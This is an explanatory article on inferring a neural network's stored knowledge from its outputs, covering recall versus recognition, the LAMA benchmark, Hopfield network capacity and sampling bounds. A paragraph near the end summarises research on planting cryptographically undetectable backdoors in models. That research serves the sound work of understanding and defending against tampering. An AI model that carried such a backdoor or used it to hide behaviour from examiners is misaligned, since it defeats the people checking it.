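# Checking what a neural network knows from partial outputs

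## What it means to check a network's knowledge from its outputs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the program does well at some task. Language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to predict text. Stored facts improve these predictions. For example, a model predicts the end of "The capital of France is" much better if its weights store the city's name. Training therefore stores a great deal of factual information in the weights. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge because weights are also called parameters. It does not include anything that a user pastes into the conversation or that the system looks up on the web.

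A neural network's weights have no index, so nobody can look up the capital of France among billions of numbers. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the weights at all. Examiners therefore ask the model questions and infer from its outputs what it has stored. The result depends a good deal on how they ask.

### One fact, five tests

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at a club, the Boardwalk. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of factual recall in 13 language models, use this fact as an example. An examiner could test a model on it in at least five ways:

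- Complete a sentence: "Oasis played their first gig at the ..."
- Answer an open question: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"
- Answer the reverse question: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"
- Judge a statement: "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. True or false?"
- Choose among four options: "Where did Oasis play their first gig: the Apollo, the Boardwalk, the Haçienda or Band on the Wall?"

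A person who knows the fact will usually pass all five, but language models often pass some and fail others. A model can even give different answers when the same fact is tested with two differently worded sentences to complete. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

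Reversing a question can lower accuracy more. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got correct names 79% of the time. When they reversed the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for each parent's child, GPT-4 was right for 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The paper notes that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which would lower the 33% figure, and that small changes of wording might raise it. However, models without that kind of training showed the same gap, and Calderon and colleagues still found it in 12 of their 13 models. The gap disappeared when they had the models pick the answer from four options instead of producing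 it themselves.

A model's true-or-false judgements can also differ from its answers to open questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, then on versions of the same facts with a different answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when judging statements they tended to accept both the old and new answers.

### From text to probabilities to an answer

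Some of this disagreement comes from the way a language model produces text. The model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a vector of numbers, layer by layer, for each position in the text. Such a vector is a hidden state. From the final hidden state h the output layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, using a learned matrix W and a learned vector b:

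z = W h + b

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous by dividing the logits before the softmax. The probability of a whole answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

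P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The answer on the screen is one choice from a probability distribution, which can contain much more information than that answer. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the five most likely words that BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in sentences, offered for "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Converted from logarithms, the probabilities are about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna. The correct answer is Florence, so an examiner who sees only the top word, Rome, records a failure. Ten words drawn at random with those probabilities would include Florence at least once about 84% of the time. The top word alone can't show whether BERT "knew" the birthplace or had only picked up that Conti was probably Italian.

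*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons to distrust a single answer. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the two tokens of a wrong answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, whose product is 0.30, while those of the right answer have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, whose product is 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer because its first token is more probable. A correct answer's probability may also be split among several wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and a model that produces one may still reject the other.

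### How much the examiner can see

What an examiner can conclude depends on the access level, meaning how much of this machinery is visible.

| Access level | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| One answer | Marking the answer right or wrong |
| Many sampled answers | Estimating how often the model gives each answer |
| Token probabilities | Comparing the model's scores for candidate answers, including ones it would hardly ever produce |
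| Hidden states | Training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the internal vectors whether an answer is correct |
| Weights | All of the above, plus retraining or altering the network and watching what changes |

Access can vary within a level. To score a candidate they have chosen, examiners need the probability of every token in it. Interfaces that report only the probability of the token produced, or of the few most likely alternatives, often do not provide all of these probabilities.

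OpenAI is moving towards less access. According to its *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities (token probabilities on a logarithmic scale). It also does not support custom values for temperature or for top_p, which controls how many unlikely tokens can be sampled. An examiner can still ask the same question many times, but only with sampling settings fixed by OpenAI. OpenAI does not mention either restriction in its November entry for GPT-6.2.

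Astra also lacks a setting that switches off the model's reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off when they measured what a model had stored, because a model that reasons first can work out or guess an answer from other facts.

Users report mixed results when requesting token probabilities from OpenAI's earlier models. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who ran their own tests got the probability of the produced token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed with a server error. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. These reports are not documentation and may soon be out of date.

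By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as one from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama families, can inspect everything in the table. As a result, much of the detailed evidence on hidden states comes from small open models. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, used three models of seven to nine billion parameters. It is uncertain how well such findings apply to large commercial models, because outsiders can seldom repeat the measurements on them.

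### Recall and recognition

Completing the sentence about Oasis and answering the open questions, whether direct or reverse, are recall tests, in which the model must produce the answer itself. Judging the statement and choosing among four venues are recognition tests, in which the model is given one or more answers and must accept, reject, choose or rank them. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

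The vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognizing it in a list, and some propose dual-process models, in which the two rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. Two states fall between recall and recognition. People with a word on the tip of the tongue are confident that they know it but cannot produce it; Brown and McNeill published a study of this state in 1966. People with a feeling of knowing cannot recall an answer but predict that they would recognize it. Calderon and colleagues see a parallel in models that pick out answers they cannot produce, but do not claim that the models work like human memory. The analogy provides useful terms and perhaps some hypotheses, but not evidence about networks.

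Recognition tests need more care in scoring than recall tests, because a model can do well on them without knowing anything. Guessing earns 50% on balanced true-or-false statements and 25% on four options. A model that accepts every statement put to it will pass every test made of true statements, so the examiner must include false ones and count both kinds of failure, rejecting what is true and accepting what is false. The mix matters as well. If only one statement in ten is false, indiscriminate acceptance scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score that subtracts whatever the better of the two constant answers would earn:

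corrected score = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of false statements. The choice of distractors, the wrong answers on offer, can change the result just as much. As the same authors point out, a model will reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London". A high score against silly distractors shows little beyond a sense of what sort of thing a capital is.

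### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A test can wrongly indicate that a model knows something, and it can also miss knowledge that the model has. Both errors occurred with LAMA (Language Model Analysis), the best-known early attempt to measure factual knowledge in language models. Petroni and colleagues published it in 2019 as a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly, and many researchers used this definition for some years.

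BERT-large, the strongest model in the study, scored 32.3% on about 34,000 facts of this kind. A baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and ranks words by how often they are the right answer to that type of question scored 22%. The baseline took its frequencies from the test data, so 22% is the most such a strategy could score. Still, a system with no information about any individual subject could have achieved a good part of BERT's score. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, cites later findings that BERT could guess LAMA answers from superficial features of the words, and that its accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations.

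LAMA also missed some of what the models knew. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT's first choice was "dogs". The answer key had "dog", which BERT ranked third, so the strict measure counted a failure. For some relations, a different sentence template would have produced more correct answers. Petroni and colleagues knew this and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models knew. But that follows only if the test's only errors are missed knowledge. Lucky or cue-driven answers raise the score, and when both kinds of error are possible, the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

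A test that credits fewer guesses tends to miss more of what a model knows. An examiner who requires correct answers to four wordings of the same question will credit fewer guesses but fail more models because of an awkward phrase. Adding a page of context before the question has the opposite effect. It brings out facts that the question alone would miss, but it also gives the model more to guess from.

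### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Whether a result counts as an error at all depends on what "knows" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

In the loosest sense, which LAMA uses, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly for a single wording of the question. A stricter sense requires correct answers however the question is worded, so a model that switches between Berlin and Hamburg does not qualify. Calderon and colleagues require a version of this for a fact to count as known, and a weaker condition for it to count as encoded. In a third sense, a model knows a fact if an examiner can read the information from its internal states, whatever the model answers. To compare this with outward behaviour, Gekhman and colleagues measure how often any given method of scoring answers ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. How reliably methods that examine internal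 states detect stored facts remains an open question.

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it knows a fact, because they use different senses of "know". A model might complete the sentence about Oasis, fail the reverse question, and have hidden states from which a probe can tell the Boardwalk from the Apollo. It knows the fact if one correct answer or readable internal states are enough, but not if it must answer correctly however the question is asked.

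Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but requires a belief to cohere with the rest of what one believes. A model would need high confidence in the fact relative to the alternatives, equal confidence in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it. Nobody could check this in full, since any fact has endlessly many consequences. J. L. Austin's more practical account requires only that the model probably get the relevant consequences right. For example, a model that places Lionel Messi at a new club should also place him in the right league and country. Robert Nozick, as they present him, requires a justification, which for a model might be a rationale or a trace back to its training data.

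Linda Zagzebski holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from a process aimed at truth, which rules out lucky guesses. Applying this to a network would require distinguishing recall from guessing inside it. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, so it can't be analyzed in other terms. The paper adapts his view to models by saying that a model knows a fact if the fact belongs to its "knowledge bank". On a permissive reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. A more interesting reading requires a distinct store of knowledge inside the network, and the paper reports that no known work had identified one.

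They criticize research in the LAMA tradition for relying loosely on true belief, or on Austin's account, without checking the related facts that both require a model to get right. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two professions preferred different definitions. None of the five definitions specifies which test to run on the Oasis fact. One correctly filled blank is not enough to credit a model with knowledge under any of them, except Williamson's on its most permissive reading.

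## Why recognition needs less stored information than recall

If a language model can pick the Boardwalk from a list of four clubs as the venue of Oasis's first gig, but cannot name it unaided, it may have stored some information about the gig but not enough to produce the answer. The possible gap between recognition and recall is easiest to calculate in a much simpler network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982. The same weights can be tested for both recall and recognition, and a few lines of algebra give the limits of each.

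### Recall in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has N units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and a weight for every pair of units. A memory is a pattern, meaning one particular assignment of +1 and −1 to all the units. To store P patterns, the learning rule multiplies the values of each pair of units in every pattern and sums the products:

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ sᵢ(p) sⱼ(p)

Here sᵢ(p) is the value of unit i in pattern p, and no unit has a weight to itself. The weight between two units is positive if they mostly agree across the patterns and negative if they mostly differ.

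Recall starts from a cue, such as a stored pattern with some of its units wrong. Each unit multiplies the current values x of the other units by the weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, then xᵢ = sign(hᵢ)

The units repeat this update until none of them changes. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, compares the process to settling at the bottom of a valley. Each stored memory has its own valley, and if there are not too many memories, the network ends up in the valley closest to the cue.

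To see why recall breaks down, take random patterns and set the units to pattern 1. The total hᵢ then splits into two parts. Pattern 1 contributes its own value, a signal of size 1 in the right direction. The other patterns contribute roughly N × P random terms of +1 or −1, all divided by N. A sum of NP such terms has variance NP, and dividing it by N divides the variance by N², so the noise on each unit has variance

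NP / N² = P/N

A unit takes the wrong value when the noise opposes the signal and is larger than 1. In a network of 1,000 units with 50 patterns, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, so this almost never happens. Even a cue with 100 wrong units leaves a signal of 0.8, and one round of updates reduces the average number of wrong units to below one.

With 138 patterns, the standard deviation is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the units are wrong after the first update. Each wrong unit weakens the signal to the others, which can make more of them wrong. According to Tyulmankov's (2024) review, *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, fewer than 1.5% of units end up wrong as long as P stays below 0.138N. With more patterns, the errors multiply and the network no longer settles near the pattern it started from.

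The noise calculation explains why the limit is proportional to N, but the figure of 0.138 comes from statistical mechanics, which can account for errors that cause further errors. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, obtains 0.1379 or 0.1382, depending on how far he carries the approximation, and cites 0.113 as a rigorous lower bound. Recalling every unit perfectly is harder, so the limit falls to about N/(2 ln N), or about 72 patterns for 1,000 units.

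### Recognition in the same network

For a recognition test, the examiner sets the units to a candidate pattern and calculates a single number, the energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ = −½ Σᵢ xᵢ hᵢ

The energy is low when each unit's state is consistent with the total input it receives from the other units. Calculating the energy doesn't require the network to settle, so no unit has to change state.

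For a stored pattern, each of the N products xᵢhᵢ equals 1 plus noise, so they add up to about N and the energy is about −N/2. A new random pattern has no signal, so its energy is about 0. The noise in each product has variance P/N. If these N noise terms were independent, their sum would have variance P, but each weight enters the sum twice, once for unit i and once for unit j, which doubles the variance to 2P. The factor of ½ in the energy divides the variance by four, so the noise in the energy has variance P/2 and standard deviation √(P/2).

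The natural threshold is halfway, at −N/4: the examiner calls anything below it familiar and anything above it new. A mistake requires noise of more than N/4 in the wrong direction. A normal distribution has 1% of its mass beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so an error rate of 1% on each side allows

N/4 = 2.33 × √(P/2), which gives P = N² / (8 × 2.33²) ≈ 0.023 N²

A network of 1,000 units that can recall about 138 patterns can recognize about 23,000. At that load, the stored patterns have an average energy of −500, with a standard deviation of about 107. The noise on any one unit is almost five times its signal, and 42% of the units would flip as soon as recall began. Recall fails because it requires nearly every unit to be right. Recognition still works because it requires only the sum over all 1,000 units, each of which favors the right value slightly on average.

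Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, derive the same capacity of 0.023N². They point out that this method needs something outside the network to compute the energy, which makes it unsuitable as a model of the brain. They therefore designed a network with two processing layers that computes the familiarity decision itself but has about half the capacity, 0.012N². Their simulations closely matched that prediction. Lowering the permitted error rate from 1% to one in a million reduces the capacity to about 0.003N², which is still proportional to N².

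In a separate derivation, Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, put the recognition capacity at N²/2, or half a million patterns for 1,000 units. Their figure is higher because they count patterns until the signal is only as large as the noise, at which point a halfway threshold misjudges about 31% of cases. At the 1% standard, their formula also gives 0.023N². In their simulations, old and new patterns became hard to tell apart by energy within about five rounds of updating, so an examiner has to read the energy before the network settles.

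### One bit against N bits

The usual explanation is that recall requires more information per item than recognition. Recalling a pattern of N binary units takes about N bits, while recognizing it takes only one binary value, familiar or new. According to Tyulmankov, a network with N² weights that each store about one bit can hold roughly N items of N bits or N² items of one bit.

A better learning rule raises the limit on recall but does not close the gap with recognition. Tyulmankov describes a rule that removes the interference between patterns and raises the recall limit from 0.138N to N. The best possible weights raise it to 2N for random patterns, but the cue must then be almost perfect. Newer versions of the Hopfield network recall far more patterns for the same number of input units, but they use an extra layer of units and therefore more weights.

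The figure of one bit needs a correction, though. One bit is the length of the verdict, and storing what is needed to reach it costs more. A memory that accepts a stored pattern and rejects 99 out of 100 others has to narrow down the possibilities by a factor of 100. In general, a yes-or-no memory with a false-alarm rate of ε needs at least about

log₂(1/ε) bits per item

At 1% this comes to 6.6 bits. For the network of 1,000 units, 23,000 patterns at 6.6 bits each make about 150,000 bits, while 138 recalled patterns of 1,000 bits each make 138,000. These totals are close partly by luck, because the two tests have different error tolerances. Still, the network seems to hold a similar amount of information in both cases, whether spread over many patterns or concentrated in a few.

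The formula also shows why a good recognizer can't achieve recall just by testing every candidate. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of 1,000 units, and a recognizer with a false-alarm rate of 1% would accept a hundredth of them. To single out the right one, it would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which would require storing 1,000 bits, the same as for recall.

### Close distractors and related memories

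The figure of 23,000 assumes that the examiner's false patterns are random, so that each differs from any stored pattern in about half its units. An examiner who writes plausible wrong answers is doing something much harder on the network. Suppose the network has to choose between a stored pattern and a copy of it with k units changed, by taking whichever has the lower energy. The same kind of noise calculation gives a capacity, at 1% errors, of

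P ≈ k(N − k) / 5.4

For N = 1,000 this works out as follows.

| Units changed in the distractor | Patterns the network can hold with 1% errors |
|---|---|
| 500 (a random pattern) | about 46,000 |
| 100 | about 17,000 |
| 10 | about 1,800 |
| 1 | about 185 |

The top row is twice the earlier 23,000 because comparing two candidates with each other is easier than judging one against a fixed threshold. The bottom row is close to the recall limit because choosing between two patterns that differ in one unit is the same task as recalling that unit. When only unit i differs, the two energies differ by 2xᵢhᵢ, and the sign of xᵢhᵢ also determines whether the unit keeps its value during recall. Recognition is therefore easier than recall mainly when the alternatives differ in many units, and a multiple-choice test with very close distractors can be nearly as demanding as a recall test.

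Close distractors are an even bigger problem when the network judges one pattern at a time. A copy with 10% of its units changed keeps 64% of the stored pattern's energy shift. This is above the halfway threshold, so the network classifies the copy as familiar. That may be useful when the same object appears at a slightly different angle, but it makes the network fail tests that depend on small differences.

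Loose resemblance to many stored items can also produce a false memory. Bogacz and colleagues showed a network of 50 units 15 patterns that each shared a fifth of their bits with a target pattern, which they never showed it. The network classified the target as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 runs. Similarly, after hearing "sugar", "sour", "taste" and "chocolate", many people will say that "sweet" was on the list.

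Random patterns are also unrealistically easy to store, because real memories overlap. Bogacz and Brown (2003), in *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, simulated recognition networks with 200 units and inputs with a correlation of only 0.04. In the network that used Hopfield's kind of learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, capacity fell to less than a fifth of its value for uncorrelated patterns. The loss grows with network size. At a correlation of 0.01, capacity was about 90% of the uncorrelated value with 100 units but about 50% with 300.

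Correlation between patterns reduces capacity because features common to many patterns take up most of the weights, leaving little room for what is particular to each one. An "anti-Hebbian" rule, which weakens connections from active inputs instead of strengthening them, largely ignores the common features, and a network that used it kept almost 90% of its capacity at the 0.04 level. How much correlation hurts therefore depends on the learning rule. Correlation doesn't clearly favour recall over recognition, since recall with Hopfield's rule also deteriorates badly when patterns are correlated.

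### When people recall what they do not recognize

Human memory mostly fits the prediction. Bogacz and Brown cite a 1973 experiment by Lionel Standing in which people saw 10,000 pictures and were later 83% accurate at picking pictures they had seen over new ones. Fusi notes that people recognize far more words from a list than they can recall.

Recall may also fail for items that are fully stored. Fusi describes a model of list recall by Romani, Tsodyks and colleagues in which every word is firmly in memory. Each recalled word leads to the most similar other word on the list, excluding the one recalled just before it, until the search enters a loop and never reaches the remaining words. The model predicts that people will recall about √(3πp/2) words from a list of p, or about 22 from a list of 100, and its predictions agree well with experiments on long lists. A gap between recognition and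 recall therefore does not by itself prove that the missing items are only partly stored.

People can sometimes recall a word that they fail to recognize. In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, Tulving and Thomson (1973) had people study words paired with weakly related cues, such as "cold" with "ground". When later asked for words associated with "hot", people often produced "cold" but failed to recognize it as a word they had studied. They could recall it when given the cue "ground".

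This result does not contradict the counting argument, because the two tests did not give people the same information. The cue "ground" was part of what people had stored, and the recognition test left it out. The result does refute the rule of thumb that anyone who can recall an item can also recognize it. Recognition needs less stored information than recall when both tests give equal cues, but in practice the cues are often unequal.

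### From Hopfield networks to language models

The ratio of 23,000 to 138 depends on each memory being a pattern of 1,000 independent bits. Most facts are much smaller, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio in a language model. If a birthplace is one of 1,000 equally likely towns, recalling it takes about 10 bits. Judging a proposed birthplace with a false-alarm rate of 1% takes about 6.6 bits, so recognition needs about a third less information. If the false-alarm rate has to be one in 1,000, the saving disappears. The saving can be larger for long answers, such as a full quotation.

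Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, points to the same conclusion. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) study networks that store associations between a subject, a relation and an answer. They prove that the number of associations these networks can hold grows in proportion to the number of weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a Hopfield network, the number of patterns available for recall grows only with the number of units. The capacities differ because a Hopfield network must reproduce every unit of a pattern, while a transformer only has to score the right answer above the others on a fixed list, which resembles a very large multiple-choice test. The proofs concern shallow transformers and an artificial task, so they establish what such an architecture can store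 but are weaker evidence of what a large commercial model does store.

Researchers have also measured total capacity by experiment. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact often enough. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn, and measured how many bits the trained model saved in describing those strings. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. By comparison, the Hopfield network of 1,000 units stores about 0.28 bits for each of its half a million distinct weights at its recall limit.

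At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits, the equivalent of 2.5 billion ten-bit facts. That is a ceiling under favourable conditions. Real text also contains grammar, style and much else that takes up the same space, and an examiner can't tell from a total in bits whether the model holds a given fact, or whether it holds all ten bits of it or only three. Three bits would rule out seven towns in eight, which would help a good deal on a four-option question but would rarely be enough to produce the right town on an open one.

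Recall is also harder for a language model for a reason unrelated to storage. A verdict is usually one choice among a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while an answer is a sequence in which every token has to be right. If each token is correct with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones were, a five-token answer is correct with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. In real answers, the probability varies from token to token. The end of a name is often nearly certain once the beginning is in place, so most of the risk of error is in the first token or two.

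Other parts of the comparison are only an analogy. The Hopfield energy measures whether a pattern is familiar, not whether a statement is correct, and a popular misconception may be very familiar to a language model. The nearest equivalent of the energy is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer. To answer "true" or "false", the model has to learn how to turn what it has stored into a judgement, and predicting ordinary text may give it little practice at this. In the models of Davidson and colleagues, which accepted both the old and new versions of a fact, recall was more accurate than true-or-false judgement.

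If the theory is right that a partly stored fact is enough to reject distant alternatives, a model should learn to recognize a fact before it can recall it, and the interval between the two should shrink as the distractors get closer to the correct answer. Training experiments can test this prediction if they correct for guessing and for a bias towards answering "true".

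## What a finite set of answers can prove

However many questions an examiner asks, two networks can give the same answers to all of them and still differ on another question. Failures therefore can't show that a network lacks a piece of knowledge unless the examiner makes assumptions about the unasked questions, though correct answers can show that it has the knowledge if they are hard to guess. With suitable assumptions, a few hundred answers can support fairly definite conclusions.

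### Two networks that agree on every question asked

A small network that receives 20 yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes-or-no answer has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible input combinations. An examiner who has tried a million of them still has 48,576 left, and any set of answers to those would be consistent with the answers already seen.

It is also easy to build a network that differs from another on a single input. Code each input value as +1 or −1, choose a target input x* with d values, and add one unit that computes

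max(0, x · x* − (d − 1))

The product x · x* equals d if the input matches the target exactly and is at most d − 2 otherwise. The unit therefore outputs 1 for the target and 0 for every other input. If the weight between this unit and the output is large enough, the unit reverses the network's answer to the target without changing any other answer.

There are less contrived examples in ordinary language models. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but an examiner who asked it only to name Pfeiffer's son would not have learned this.

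Cryptography can make hidden behavior even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor, meaning a way to change its output on inputs prepared with a secret key. The general method uses digital signatures, so an examiner without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Cryptographers assume that such forgery is computationally infeasible. For some training methods, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to an examiner who has the weights and the training data. These results concern deliberate tampering and don't suggest that ordinary models hide knowledge this way, but they rule out a test that works on every possible network.

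### Learning a rule by asking questions

In 1988 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a theory of what a learner can work out by asking a teacher questions. The learner wants to identify an unknown rule exactly and can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner presents one example and asks whether it satisfies the rule. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the rule and asks whether it is right. If the guess is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample.

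Anyone who can run a network can make membership queries, because the network's output is the reply. But learning a rule from membership queries alone can take impossibly long. If a rule accepts exactly one combination of 204 yes-or-no values, a learner might have to try nearly all 2²⁰⁴ combinations to find it. A single equivalence query with the guess "accept nothing" would return that combination as a counterexample.

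Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, used this theory to extract rules from a trained network. Their rules are Horn clauses, a simple kind of if-then statement, such as "if it is a horse and has wings, it is a pegasus". Their algorithm starts with no rules, so it accepts everything. Suppose the first counterexample is a white horse with wings that is not a pegasus, which the network rejects. The algorithm then adds the tentative rule that white horses with wings are pegasuses. The next counterexample is a brown horse with wings that is not a pegasus. The two cases share only "horse" and "wings", so the algorithm queries the network on a case with just those features. If the network rejects that too, the algorithm drops colour from the rule. With a teacher that can answer equivalence queries, the algorithm will identify any set of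 Horn rules exactly.

### Random tests in place of a teacher

A network can't answer equivalence queries, so the examiner has to approximate them with random tests: draw inputs at random and check whether the guess and the network agree. If they disagree on a share ε of inputs, n independent draws will miss every disagreement with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a guess about the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that it matches 299 random answers is just under 5%. About 300 random answers without a disagreement therefore give 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, and a limit of ε takes about 3/ε. A learner who tests 100 guesses in turn has 100 chances to accept a bad one by luck, so keeping the overall risk at 5% with the 1% limit takes about 760 fresh answers per guess.

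The 95% measures how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that a particular guess is good. A guess that disagrees with the network on at least 1% of inputs would pass less than one time in 20.

The bound holds only for the distribution the examiner sampled from, so 300 questions about capital cities guarantee nothing about birthplaces. Even within that distribution, 1% can be a lot of facts. Suppose a model fails on all 300 facts drawn at random from a list of 34,000, roughly the size of the LAMA collection. At 95% confidence, it could still answer up to about 340 facts on the list with the same wording, and the test puts no limit on how many it could answer with a different wording.

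### Extracting rules when some values are unknown

Persia and Ozaki encountered this dependence on the distribution in their experiment. They started with the records and one-year survival outcomes of 165 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. About 10% of the values were missing, and only eight records were complete. They converted the records into 204 yes-or-no variables and a set of if-then rules. They then trained a small network on 400 artificial cases, half of which broke a rule, so they knew which rules it should have learned. The best of 4,080 network designs reached 96% accuracy.

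Their queries could leave some values unknown. The right answer is "yes" if some way of filling in the unknown values satisfies every rule, and "no" otherwise. A "no" to a query with only a few known values is especially informative, because those values alone must be enough to break a rule.

The network rejected relatively few random cases, so a random sample that was too small often contained no counterexample, and the algorithm stopped with few rules or none. A standard formula for covering every possible set of Horn rules gave a sample size on the order of 2²⁰⁴ cases, so the experiments used a far smaller sample.

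The algorithm ran for about 60 hours, with a limit of 100 simulated equivalence queries. The extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random cases and with the original rules on 9.2%. The network disagreed with the original rules on 6.0%. The extracted set included 20 of the original rules, each with around 40 conditions. The researchers also extracted a decision tree by similar random testing, which took twice as long but disagreed with the original rules slightly less, at 8.4%. They don't report a figure for a learner that accepts everything, so it is hard to judge how good 5.8% is.

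A language model's knowledge would not fit into 204 variables, but rare cases pose the same difficulty. Random questions are least likely to test the unusual facts that a model has learned.

### Asking the same question many times

Similar arithmetic applies when an examiner samples many answers to one question. If the model gives a particular answer with probability p each time, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

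1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 50% chance of seeing it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |

If an answer never appears in 1,000 independent samples, the examiner can be 95% confident that the model's probability p of giving it is below about 0.3%, the value at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. The examiner can't conclude that p is zero.

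Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how often a model would guess right by chance. If a birthplace is one of 1,000 equally likely towns, a model with no information would name the right town 0.1% of the time. A model that had learned enough to double that rate would still produce no correct answers in about 14% of tests with 1,000 samples. A single correct answer doesn't prove much either, because the uninformed model would produce at least one in 63% of such tests.

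Repeated sampling shows that a model knows an answer only if the right answer appears clearly more often than guessing would explain, or if it is too long to guess, as with the passages of training text that researchers have recovered this way. A model may still hold the information when its probability of giving the right answer is near zero. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, even though a ranking based on the model's hidden states put them first.

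The sampling settings also change p. If one single-token answer is 100 times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is about 720 times as probable at temperature 0.7. A top-p cutoff can reduce an unlikely token's probability to exactly zero, so that no number of samples would produce it. On GPT-6 Astra, where users can't adjust these settings, the bound applies to the probability under the settings OpenAI has chosen.

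### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Sometimes the examiner has no particular answer in mind and wants to know how much more would come out with further sampling. The missing mass is the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared yet. If a model has named 500 diseases so far, the missing mass is the probability that the next disease it names will be new.

I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953. It came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The estimate is the number of items seen exactly once, n₁, divided by the number of samples:

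missing mass ≈ n₁ / n

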